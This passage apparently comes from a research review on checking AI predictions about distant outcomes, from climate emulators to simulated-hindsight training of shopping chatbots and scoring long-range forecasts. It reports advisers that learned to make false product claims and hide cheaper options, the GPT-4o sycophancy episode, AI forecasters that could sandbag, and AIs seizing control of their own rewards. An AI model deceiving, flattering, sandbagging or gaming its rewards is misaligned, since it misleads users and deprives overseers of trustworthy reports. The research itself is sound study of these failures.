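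The organisers then raised all the sea temperatures by 2 or 4°C, and the models' predictions diverged. There are no observations to show which was right. Beucler and colleagues conclude that success on the historical climate is necessary but not sufficient.

### Training on winter and testing on summer

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues looked for a test that uses real observations in *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026). The atmosphere obeys the same physical laws in winter and summer, but its temperature and humidity differ greatly. A network that has learned those laws from winter data should also work in summer. The idea comes from emergent constraints, some of which use the seasons to narrow projections of warming.

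To measure how much conditions differ between two periods, the researchers used the *energy distance*:

ED = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are random draws from the first period, Y and Y′ are random draws from the second, and E means the average. The formula compares the differences between the periods with the differences within each one. Suppose the temperatures are 10 and 12°C in one period and 14 and 16°C in the other. A draw from the first period differs from a draw from the second by 4°C on average. Two draws from the same period differ by an average of 1°C, because half the time they are equal and half the time they differ by 2°C. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 4 − 1 − 1 = 6. It would be zero if the two periods had identical temperatures. The same formula can combine several variables, such as temperature, rainfall and water vapour, after they are converted to a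 common scale.

The researchers then designed up to 200 small networks that predict monthly rainfall from temperature, water vapour and a measure of air pressure. They trained each design twice, once on the cool season and once on 1979–1988. They tested the first copy on the warm season and the second on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that did better across seasons also tended to do better across the 40-year shift. The link was unreliable where the climate had changed too little to separate good designs from bad ones.

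This is useful evidence for choosing between designs, but it doesn't show how large a design's errors will be in 2070. At the observed trend of 0.23°C per decade, the world warmed by only about 0.9°C between the two periods. Summer also differs from winter mainly in sunlight, not carbon dioxide, and is too short for the deep ocean to warm. An emulator trained on whole years already has data on hot months, but in 2070 it may have to predict summers hotter than any in its training data.

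The researchers also trained 336 networks to calculate small-scale processes, such as clouds and radiation, inside a physical climate model. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the season being tested. For example, if a winter-trained network has an average error of 3 in summer and a summer-trained network has an error of 2, the ratio is 1.5. This ratio tended to rise with the energy distance for all seven types of network.

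Performance did not always worsen with distance from the training data. For example, networks that calculated radiation and were trained on December to February did better in March to May than in September to November, although March to May was further away by energy distance. That measure combines many variables, only some of which affect radiation. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested seven designs on one simulated dataset and did not test ACE2 or NeuralGCM.

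Dividing a problem according to its physics is a promising way to make neural networks more robust. Researchers tested a simple physical formula for radiation at the surface, with 38 adjustable numbers, that treats clear and cloudy skies separately and uses only the inputs that matter for each. Its accuracy fell less than that of the other models when the season changed, but it was the least accurate in the season used to fit it. The researchers then kept the division between clear and cloudy skies and replaced the formulas with small networks. This combined model held up better in other seasons than ordinary networks and was much more accurate than the formula in the season used for fitting. The approach depends on experts knowing how to divide the problem, which is easier for radiation than for processes they understand less well.

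### The ocean of 6,000 years ago

In the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, Earth's orbit was slightly different, which changed how much sunlight each region received in each season. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, tested whether an ocean emulator could handle this change. Nobody measured the ocean then, so they used a physical model's simulation of the period as the right answer. They trained the emulator on about 290 years of the same model's pre-industrial simulation, then gave it the mid-Holocene simulation's values for sunlight, winds and heat entering the ocean.

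In the top 500 metres of the Pacific, the emulator reproduced the pattern of changes in the seasons well, with a correlation of 0.87, but the changes were only about two-thirds as large as they should have been. An ordinary test would not have revealed this weakness, because when the researchers ran two emulators, each in the climate it was trained on, the difference between them was almost exactly the right size.

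The emulator did worse on slow changes. Between 200 and 1,000 metres down, its pattern of long-term warming and cooling was almost uncorrelated with the correct one (0.01), partly because it missed cooling that builds up gradually. Projections for 2070 depend on these slow processes. In the tropical Pacific, a simpler network that used only surface conditions, not the state of the ocean below, matched the pattern of long-term change at least as well as the emulator. A good match near the surface is therefore weak evidence that an emulator has learned how the ocean works.

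Subel and Zanna also compared versions of the emulator saved at different points in training. Developers commonly keep the version with the lowest average error on withheld data from the training climate. But versions with similar or lower error could be much worse at predicting the response to mid-Holocene conditions. In one training run, the correlation between the emulator's response and the correct one in the Pacific was between 0.44 and 0.67 over roughly the first 50 passes through the data, but averaged 0.21 after that. In the Atlantic, it fell to about zero.

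The researchers reported results from an early version of the pre-industrial emulator, before this decline. They could identify the decline only because they had the mid-Holocene answer to check against. A developer choosing an emulator for 2070 has no such answer and could easily pick a worse version.

The mid-Holocene is also an easier test than the future. Carbon dioxide was about 264 parts per million, close to the pre-industrial level of 284, while today it is above 420. In every region, at most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene ocean's temperature and salinity values fell outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with about twice the pre-industrial carbon dioxide. Subel and Zanna chose this easier period to find weaknesses before moving to harder tests. An emulator that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable for 2070, but passing it doesn't guarantee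 reliability.

### Emissions the models had not seen

In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested three neural network emulators on the kind of change that matters most for 2070. The emulators predicted temperature and rainfall from carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and soot. The researchers trained them on simulations of 1850 to 2014 from two physical models, then tested them on 2015 to 2023 and on scenarios with low and very high emissions up to 2100. The table shows how much the error changed under very high emissions, compared with the error on withheld data from 1850 to 2014. Each range covers the two physical models.

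| Network | Change in temperature error | Change in rainfall error |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | −3.9% to −2.7% | +4.7% to +7.2% |
| ConvLSTM | −4.6% to −3.4% | +3.5% to +6.7% |
| ClimaX | +6.3% to +8.2% | +6.9% to +8.4% |

Rainfall predictions got worse for every network, while temperature predictions improved slightly for two of the three. The researchers suggest that temperature follows carbon dioxide fairly steadily, whereas rainfall depends on local moisture and on thresholds. A water manager who checked only the temperature predictions would therefore overestimate the networks' reliability.

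ClimaX had the lowest error in every test but also the largest percentage increases in error. It also had the advantage of earlier training on historical simulations from many physical models, possibly including the two used here. As in backtests of language models, such a leak can make a model look more accurate than it is.

These percentages are hard to interpret because all three networks were inaccurate even on familiar data, with errors of 0.8 to 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators. A network that already performs poorly on familiar data has less accuracy to lose, so a small percentage increase in error doesn't show that it is robust. The study is better evidence that rainfall is harder to extrapolate than that simple networks are safer than ClimaX.

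This test includes the higher greenhouse gas levels expected in 2070, unlike tests that change the season or orbit. But the answers used to check the AI's predictions again come from physical models, which may be wrong about 2070.

### Where emulators are useful

Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, argue that emulators can do work that would take too much computing with physical models, such as estimating the risk of rare events. At 775 simulated years a day, an emulator could produce 7,750 years of weather in ten days, including about 78 once-in-a-century heatwaves. A 50-year physical simulation would probably include one or none. The estimate would be most reliable for a climate the training data cover well. Beucler and colleagues note that AI weather models can do worse than physical models on record-breaking events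 missing from their training data.

Emulators can also fill gaps between scenarios that physical models have already simulated. Clark and colleagues describe an earlier version of ACE that was trained on simulations with one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. It accurately reproduced the physical model's climate at three times the recent level. A government could use such an emulator to compare many emission paths within the range of the training simulations. Other emulators add local detail to coarse projections, which could help places that can't afford their own detailed simulations. But Schmidt and colleagues warn that where weather records are sparse, an emulator may reproduce or amplify the errors in its training data.

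They are more sceptical about using emulators to project future climates, because emulators do not explicitly represent feedbacks such as melting sea ice, which exposes darker water that absorbs more sunlight. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that broader training data can overcome some of these limits, though their emulator still used simplified or prescribed oceans and sea ice. Emulators have also seen little practical use so far. Schmidt and colleagues examined 60 papers that had cited ACE2 by June 2026 and found that only two used it to answer a practical research question.

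An emulator trained only on past weather would be a poor choice for designing a dam that must cope with the rainfall of 2070. An emulator trained on simulations of warmer climates could help the engineers examine many more possible floods, as long as they also use emulators of other physical models. They need several because an accurate emulator would reproduce the result of its own physical model, and the transient climate responses (TCRs) of the Norwegian and French models differ by more than 1°C.

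## Training AI advisers on simulated consequences

Like climate emulators, AI advisers can learn from simulations of outcomes that nobody can observe yet. Developers can simulate what would happen if someone followed the advice and show the result to whoever rates the advice. This method made a shopping chatbot much more truthful in a 2025 study. It is less promising for advice about a new bridge paint, because a simulation of the next 50 years can only include the kinds of damage that engineers already know about.

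### Rating advice too early

In ordinary RLHF, raters judge advice soon after reading it. If the value of the advice depends on what happens later, raters have to predict the outcome, and the adviser's own answer may be their main evidence. An adviser can therefore get a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the rater too optimistic.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Before training, high ratings may be a good sign that advice is useful. But training reinforces whatever raises the ratings, including exaggeration, so they become a less reliable sign of usefulness. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

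OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it, but it flattered people and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that the new signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

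Asking raters to consider the long-term effects of advice doesn't solve the problem on its own, because they can only predict those effects. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) asked raters to rank advice by how much it would help someone in the longer term, as well as by what the person would want to hear now, but acknowledges that the longer-term help is "anticipated rather than observed".

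### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they give a rating. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It replaces the *foresight value* of a conversation, which is how well the user expects things to turn out, with its *hindsight value*, which is how well they turn out in the simulation. In simplified notation:

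Foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s)

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a TV has 8K resolution, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect from acting on the advice. The user's beliefs are b, and the simulator's are P. The conversation affects what the user does in both formulas, but it affects the estimate of what the world is like only in the first.

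Suppose a buyer needs an 8K TV, and a purchase is worth 1 if the TV has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The buyer first thinks there is a 50% chance that the TV has 8K, so the foresight value of buying is 0. If the chatbot claims that it does and the buyer becomes 90% sure, the foresight value rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A simulator that puts the chance at 10% gives a hindsight value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, whatever the chatbot claims. The false claim therefore earns a reward under foresight, but under hindsight it earns a penalty because it leads to a bad purchase.

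### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had access to all the features, although some were marked as unspecified. The user had one essential requirement and had to ask the chatbot about the features.

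The advisers were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcome and rated the service by comparing two conversations. There were 11,000 of these comparisons for each task. Some ratings were made without the outcome, and others with "partial hindsight", such as whether the chosen product met the requirement.

The researchers measured true utility separately from the ratings. A user who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase did not meet the requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K TV when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

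As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task with one of the training methods. Satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What raters saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| An outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| An outcome simulated by Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

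A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought something that failed their requirement. They would have done better to buy nothing, so this is an example of the strong form of Goodhart's law. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended a $1,010 TV as the cheapest with 8K, although the TV's resolution was unspecified. With hindsight, utility rose to 0.18, still far below the 1 that a perfect adviser would score if every user had a suitable option. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

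Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

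| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. The differences in the other three rows were far too large to be due to chance. This is good evidence that simulated hindsight can help real people, although the purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' answers were written in advance, and the study took about five minutes.

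The hindsight method also allowed a subtler kind of bad advice. One simulated user wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the expensive one. The user bought it, and it met the requirement. Raters with partial hindsight never learn about the options the user didn't choose, so they can't penalise this omission. The road agency, likewise, wouldn't learn how the paint it rejected would have performed.

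### Why an imperfect simulator can help

The simulator doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes are independent of what the adviser tells the user, so the adviser gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations. Developers can ensure this independence by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The third row of the results table supports the argument. Llama-2-7B simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but using it still raised utility from −0.71 to 0.12.

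Raters also need to see far enough ahead. Suppose benefits count for γ times as much with each year of delay. The paper proves that stopping the simulation after N years changes the estimated difference between two advisers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits in a year. If γ is 0.97, a 10-year simulation could miss up to 72% of the largest possible difference, and a 50-year simulation up to 21%. For a TV, a single evening is long enough to find out whether it has 8K.

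But the argument covers only one kind of cheating. Although the adviser can't change the simulator's mistakes, training can still teach it to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. This hardly matters in the shop, because the product's features determine whether it meets the requirement.

### Replaying a strategy game

Games avoid the errors of an imperfect simulation because a computer can save a game, play it to the end several times and record the real results. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) did this with Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build civilisations over many turns.

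The game shows a running score, but a player who invests in growth may be behind now and ahead later. The researchers call a pair of positions a *scoreboard trap* if the one with the higher current score leads to the worse final result:

Score(A) > Score(B), but Y(A) < Y(B)

Here Y is the final score averaged over repeated continuations, usually eight, played by the game's built-in bots. Traps made up 26% of the Freeciv pairs with a clear difference in outcome. Across eight games, their share ranged from 8% in backgammon to 68% in Othello.

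Five leading language models identified the better position in only 26 to 34% of Freeciv traps, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate. On other pairs, the models were right 79 to 82% of the time. Their low accuracy on traps partly reflects how the researchers chose them, since any judge that relies on the current score will get them wrong. But warning the models that the score could be misleading raised their accuracy only to between 32 and 38%.

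The researchers then trained a much smaller model on pairs labelled with final results. It was right on 77.5% of traps and 88% of other pairs. If 26% of pairs are traps, its overall accuracy would be about 85%, compared with 69% for GPT-6 Astra.

The source of the labels made a large difference in a smaller experiment, in which the researchers trained two copies of the same model on the same 3,592 pairs. The copy trained on labels from replayed results got 61% of traps right. The copy trained on labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, another leading model, got 39%, close to the 33% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored. Training an adviser on another AI's predictions about the distant future can pass on that AI's mistakes in the same way.

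Better judgments did not always produce a better player. When a Freeciv agent started with 80 turns left, rewards from the trained judge improved it by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 for rewards based on the final score and 0.8 for rewards based on the current score. But after training on the full 120-turn game, there was practically no difference between the best agent that used the judge, which averaged 23.4 points, and the agents trained on current and final scores, which averaged 23.3 and 23.2.

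The judge was least useful when the delay was longest. In turns 10 to 29, its estimates correlated only weakly with the final scores (about 0.1), so the researchers got better results by using other rewards early in the game. The judge also got only 59% of traps right under a different set of rules. Even for replays, the correlation with a game's actual final score fell from 0.98 in 60-turn games to 0.58 in 80-turn games, because the same position can lead to many different endings.

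### From games to corrosion

The replays were reliable because the researchers had the real game engine, which contains every rule of the game. Nobody can replay the years from 2026 to 2076 for a real bridge to compare one paint with another.

A study described by MIT Sloan simulated people who followed AI advice on spending and investing from age 22 to 89. The simulation could draw on known patterns in how incomes, jobs and taxes typically change over a lifetime. Such a simulation can expose advice that would leave most people short of money, but it could miss a future change in pensions or taxes.

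Developers can also build real knowledge into a corrosion simulator, such as how fast salt water attacks exposed steel. Training an adviser on the simulator's results should discourage it from misreporting a laboratory test or ignoring a known kind of rust. But the agency mainly needs to know whether the new coating will fail in some way that older coatings didn't, and the simulator can show that only if its developers already know it.

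### When the simulator omits a failure mode

Suppose the new coating's bond to the steel slowly weakens and the coating peels after about 25 years, but the simulator models only rust. In the simulation, the coating has a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, but its real chance is 30%. Compared with the usual paint, the new coating saves the agency $2 million if it lasts and costs an extra $3 million if it fails.

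| Advice | Average result in the simulator | Average result in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Use the new coating | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = +$1.5 million | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −$1.5 million |
| Warn about peeling and use the usual paint | $0 | $0 |

Training will favour the first answer. The adviser might have read chemistry papers that point to peeling, but each time it raises the warning, the simulated bridge does well with the new coating and the warning looks like a costly false alarm. Training therefore rewards the adviser for ignoring a failure mode that the simulator leaves out. Immediate ratings could work better here if the raters were coating experts who recognised the danger.

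Testing the trained adviser in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the adviser and the simulator share the error. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned simulators for robots and vehicles, warns that a model used to train a policy can't by itself certify that policy. The solar panel tests that missed the cracking backsheets had a similar gap, but a flawed simulator also trains the adviser to repeat its error.

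In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot and trained it on recordings of the robot walking, none of which included a fall. Singh then used three versions of the simulator to train walking controllers. At most 0.2% of runs in the simulators ended in a fall, but the controllers fell every time in a separate physics model.

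The simulated rewards were also misleading. The three failed controllers earned rewards of 3.8 to 5.1 in their own simulators. A controller trained in the original developers' simulator earned 2.1 there but fell in only 10% of its physics tests. The failed controllers had also moved into conditions much further from the training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of problem *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation goes beyond the range where a measure tracks the goal.

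### How accurate the simulator would need to be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) mathematically studies simulators that rank one policy above another when the other would do better in reality. It proves that if policies can vary continuously, any simulator that doesn't rank them exactly as they rank in reality will put some pair in the wrong order, except in trivial cases where all policies are equally good.

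Many such mistakes would be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates a "safe horizon" within which large ones are impossible:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The simulator's error, δ, is the largest difference between its probabilities for the next step and the real ones. The tolerance, ε, is the largest mistake in the ranking that the user will accept. Suppose a bridge earns one point for each year without major repair and the agency tolerates mistakes of up to one point. The formula for the safe horizon in years then simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. With an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 years. A 50-year horizon requires an error of at most 1/49², or about 0.04%. If the simulator omits a kind of peeling that has a 3% chance of starting in a given year, the safe horizon is less than seven years.

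This is a guarantee for the worst case, so a much less accurate simulator could still choose correctly between two particular paints. The agency also can't calculate its safe horizon, because that requires the real probability of a failure that nobody has observed.

### Reducing shared errors

Developers can test an adviser in a simulator that was not used to train it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes AI agents trained to help simulated users. One agent kept scoring well with the model that had played the user in training, but its performance fell when a different model played the user. The bridge agency could similarly use a corrosion simulator built by another team from other data, although two teams that learned from the same textbooks might both omit peeling.

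Another approach is to train the simulator to withstand exploitation. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes choosing the simulator with the smallest worst-case error across all the policies an AI might adopt. This requires evidence of how those policies perform in reality, which can take minutes to gather for a robot but takes decades for a bridge.

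The agency could also reward an adviser for identifying a failure mode that the simulator lacks, if a laboratory confirms it. Engineers could then add that failure mode to the simulator and retrain the adviser. This would help with weaknesses that a test can reveal within months, but correcting an adviser that overlooks slower damage may require rewards based on what later happens to real bridges.

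## Scoring long-range forecasts before the answer arrives

Developers can already train AI forecasters on real-world outcomes, but so far only for events that resolve within days or weeks. For a forecast about 2066, they need some other score in the meantime. Researchers have proposed several, and each measures something other than whether the forecast will come true.

### Training on real outcomes

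Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model called Qwen3-32B on news events from after its original training data ended. The model read only articles published before a cutoff date and gave the probability of a later event. A second model, which could read later news, determined whether the event had happened. The reward was the log score:

Reward = y·ln(p) + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)

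Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. A forecast of 99% scores −4.61 if the event doesn't happen, so the log score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score, which never exceeds 1.

The model made four attempts at each of 5,120 questions, and training strengthened the reasoning that led to the better scores. On 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.179, down from 0.247 before training, which was hardly better than answering 50% every time. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

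These questions resolved within days to several weeks. The developers didn't have to wait even that long, because the outcomes were known before training began. To train a model on 30-year forecasts this way, they would need to start with one whose training data ended in 1996, because later data could reveal the outcomes.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small language models to predict events that had not happened yet. Every evening, the models searched the web and made forecasts for the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The system stored each forecast with the searches and reasoning behind it. The following evening, it looked up the outcomes, calculated the Brier scores and updated the models. Over eight days, the models' accuracy and calibration generally improved.

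Even with a delay of one day, the system discarded about 36% of the questions because no answer was available when it checked. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work. If each question took 40 years to resolve, eight rounds in a row would take 320 years.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

A good record on one-month forecasts would be more useful if it predicted a good record on forecasts spanning decades. Some of the best evidence about human forecasters comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers in the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes in national borders. The researchers scored the forecasts in 2022.

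| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, non-experts | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Questions where a change occurred within 25 years | 12% | 23% |

Experts on nuclear weapons were more accurate than the other participants and than a formula that used the rate at which such changes would occur. Experts on borders were no more accurate than the other participants, and errors on that subject grew 2.5 times as fast as errors on nuclear weapons. Long-range forecasting skill therefore seems possible, but it depends on the subject, and professional expertise doesn't guarantee it.

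The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues asked about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance of being right, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as calm.

Because only one outcome occurs, scores can also favour the wrong forecasters. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years, compared with 13% for the others. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for such catastrophes because it penalises forecasters more for dismissing them than the Brier score does.

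Language models have no comparable record yet. The Freeciv experiments give some reason for doubt, since the trained judge's early-game estimates barely correlated with the final scores.

Training could also create a gap between short-range and long-range performance. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal that Redwood Research published in April 2026, Arun imagines an AI whose developers could check only forecasts that resolved within about a month against reality, so they graded longer forecasts on how good the reasoning looked. If they asked about an election three months away, the AI might write an impressive analysis without making its best forecast, even if it could make a good one.

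### Chained forecasts

Arun proposes asking the AI to forecast its own next forecast. Suppose the AI is forecasting an election on November 7. In August, it predicts its September forecast. In September, it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the election result. Developers score each of the first two forecasts against the one that follows it, and score the October forecast against the actual result.

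This closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train AI systems when rewards arrive late. Its update rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate now, V(s′) is the estimate at the next step, and r is any reward received in between. The discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. An election forecast has no reward along the way and no discounting, so r is 0 and γ is 1. With α set to 0.1, if the AI says 60% in August and 70% in September, training moves the August estimate to 61%. At the last step, the election result, coded 1 or 0, replaces V(s′).

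Arun mainly wants to give an already capable AI a reason to be honest, whereas temporal-difference learning is a way to make a system more capable. Suppose the AI cares only about rewards it will receive soon. If in August it can foresee a mistake in its September forecast, it should also be able to see the mistake in September, when making it would lose reward. The AI's best strategy at every step is therefore to forecast the real result, as long as it believes the developers will score the last forecast against that result. Otherwise, it could give any numbers that agreed with one another.

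Suppose an AI gives the new bridge coating a 90% chance of lasting 40 years, until 2066, and its developers score each year's forecast against the next year's. The first reward arrives in 2027 instead of 2066. But if the AI repeats 90% every year, it gets a perfect score each time, whether the coating's real chance is 90% or 30%. If the coating peels in 2051, the AI gets a bad score after 24 perfect ones. If the coating holds, the developers must wait until 2066 to score any forecast against the outcome and use the result to correct all the earlier ones.

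The yearly scores are more useful when new evidence arrives each year. If inspectors find in 2030 that the coating is separating from the steel, the AI should lower its forecast, and its 2029 forecast will then get a worse score. This scoring rewards an AI for anticipating what inspectors will soon find, but it doesn't reveal damage that shows no sign for 25 years.

Arun also warns that biases can build up along the chain. If the AI adds half a percentage point of optimism at every link, 40 links will add 20 points. Training can correct this, because each forecast will be slightly higher than the next. But if all the forecasts are 20 points too high, they will be consistent with one another, and only the outcome can reveal the error.

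A 40-year chain also works only if developers keep control of the rewards and someone measures the result. Open Philanthropy points out that a government agency may measure something reliably when a forecaster makes a prediction but not when the prediction comes due. Arun recommends the method mainly for events that will resolve well before AI systems could take control of their own rewards, and for forecasts that won't influence the outcome.

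### The surrogate index

Early measurements can add evidence that a chain of forecasts lacks. A single surrogate measurement can mislead, as the extra heartbeats in CAST did, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into one estimate of a long-term effect.

Suppose a school district gives tutoring to randomly chosen pupils and wants to know how it will affect their earnings at age 30. The district also has records of older pupils' test scores and later earnings, which it uses to estimate how scores predict earnings. It then predicts earnings for everyone in the experiment from their scores and compares the tutored pupils with the untutored ones. If tutoring raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and the older records link each maths point to $100 a year and each reading point to $150, the estimated effect is 4 × 100 + 2 × 150 = $700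 a year.

The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The tutored pupils were similar to the others at the start, which random assignment makes likely.
- Test scores capture the whole effect of tutoring on earnings. This is Prentice's test, applied to several measures at once. If tutoring also makes pupils more persistent, and persistence raises their earnings without raising their scores, the estimate will be too low.
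- Scores predict earnings in the same way for today's pupils as for the older ones.

The district can't test the last two assumptions before the pupils turn 30, because it doesn't yet know what anyone in the experiment will earn.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, whose results were already known. In the late 1980s, researchers had randomly assigned 5,445 people in Riverside to the programme or a control group, then tracked them for nine years (36 quarters). Athey and colleagues set aside the later results and predicted them from the first six quarters, using records of 13,725 people at three other sites to link early results to later ones.

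| | Effect on employment rate | Effect on quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first six quarters | +11.7 points | +$327 |
| Surrogate index from the first six quarters | +6.1 points | +$239 |
| Actual average over nine years | +6.4 points | +$249 |

The surrogate index gave a nearly correct estimate of the programme's effect on employment. Anyone who assumed that the early effect would last would have overestimated it by more than 80%, because the programme's benefits faded.

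The test was easier than a real forecast, though. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already in the data. It is also clear only in hindsight that six quarters were enough. The index-based estimate of the employment effect was 4.2 points with three quarters of data and only 1.1 points with one.

The third assumption also failed when Athey and colleagues checked it against the full data. People in Riverside had somewhat different long-term employment from people elsewhere with the same early results. The resulting error was small, but nobody could have known that in advance. Without the second assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without the third, the range is from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise, so in either case the early data alone can't show whether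 the programme helped.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Engineers could do the same for paint by recording how well each coating sticks and how much salt gets through it in its early years, and then how long it lasts. In the job-training test, the index predicted results over a period six times as long as the early data covered. At that ratio, a 40-year claim would need nearly seven years of measurements. The index would probably work best for paints similar to the older ones, since a new chemistry could violate the second or third assumption.

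### Markets that settle themselves

Some claims never resolve, such as how much the new coating saved compared with the paint the agency didn't use. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a way to pay forecasters without observing any outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. The market may close at random after each forecast. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, because its forecaster had the most information.

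The payment uses the log score, with the final forecast r in place of the outcome:

Score(q) = r·ln(q) + (1 − r)·ln(1 − q)

Each forecaster earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before it. Suppose the previous forecaster gave the coating a 50% chance, an engineer with a new test result says 70%, and the final forecast is 80%. Measured against the final forecast, the engineer's forecast scores −0.53 and the previous one −0.69, so the engineer earns about 0.17. If the engineer had said 30%, they would have lost 0.34. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too little new information arrives after them to judge their forecasts.

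Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster who expects everyone else to be honest does best by being honest too. The proof assumes that forecasters start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and each have independent information about the truth. In simpler schemes that pay people for agreeing, everyone can collect the reward by giving the same answer regardless of what they know. That strategy earns nothing in this scheme, because nobody improves on the forecast before theirs. Srinivasan and colleagues note that tests of such payment schemes with real people have been limited, with mixed results.

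Independence would be especially hard to achieve with AI forecasters. Twenty copies of one language model given the same weathering report would probably make the same mistakes. Suppose they all miss a slow kind of peeling and forecast 90%. A coatings expert then joins the market, recognises the danger and forecasts 30%. If the remaining copies return to 90%, the expert loses 0.79. The theory assumes that later forecasters would give the expert's warning its proper weight. Even then, the market could only combine what its participants knew, so it would miss a failure mode none of them had thought of.

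### Consistency checks

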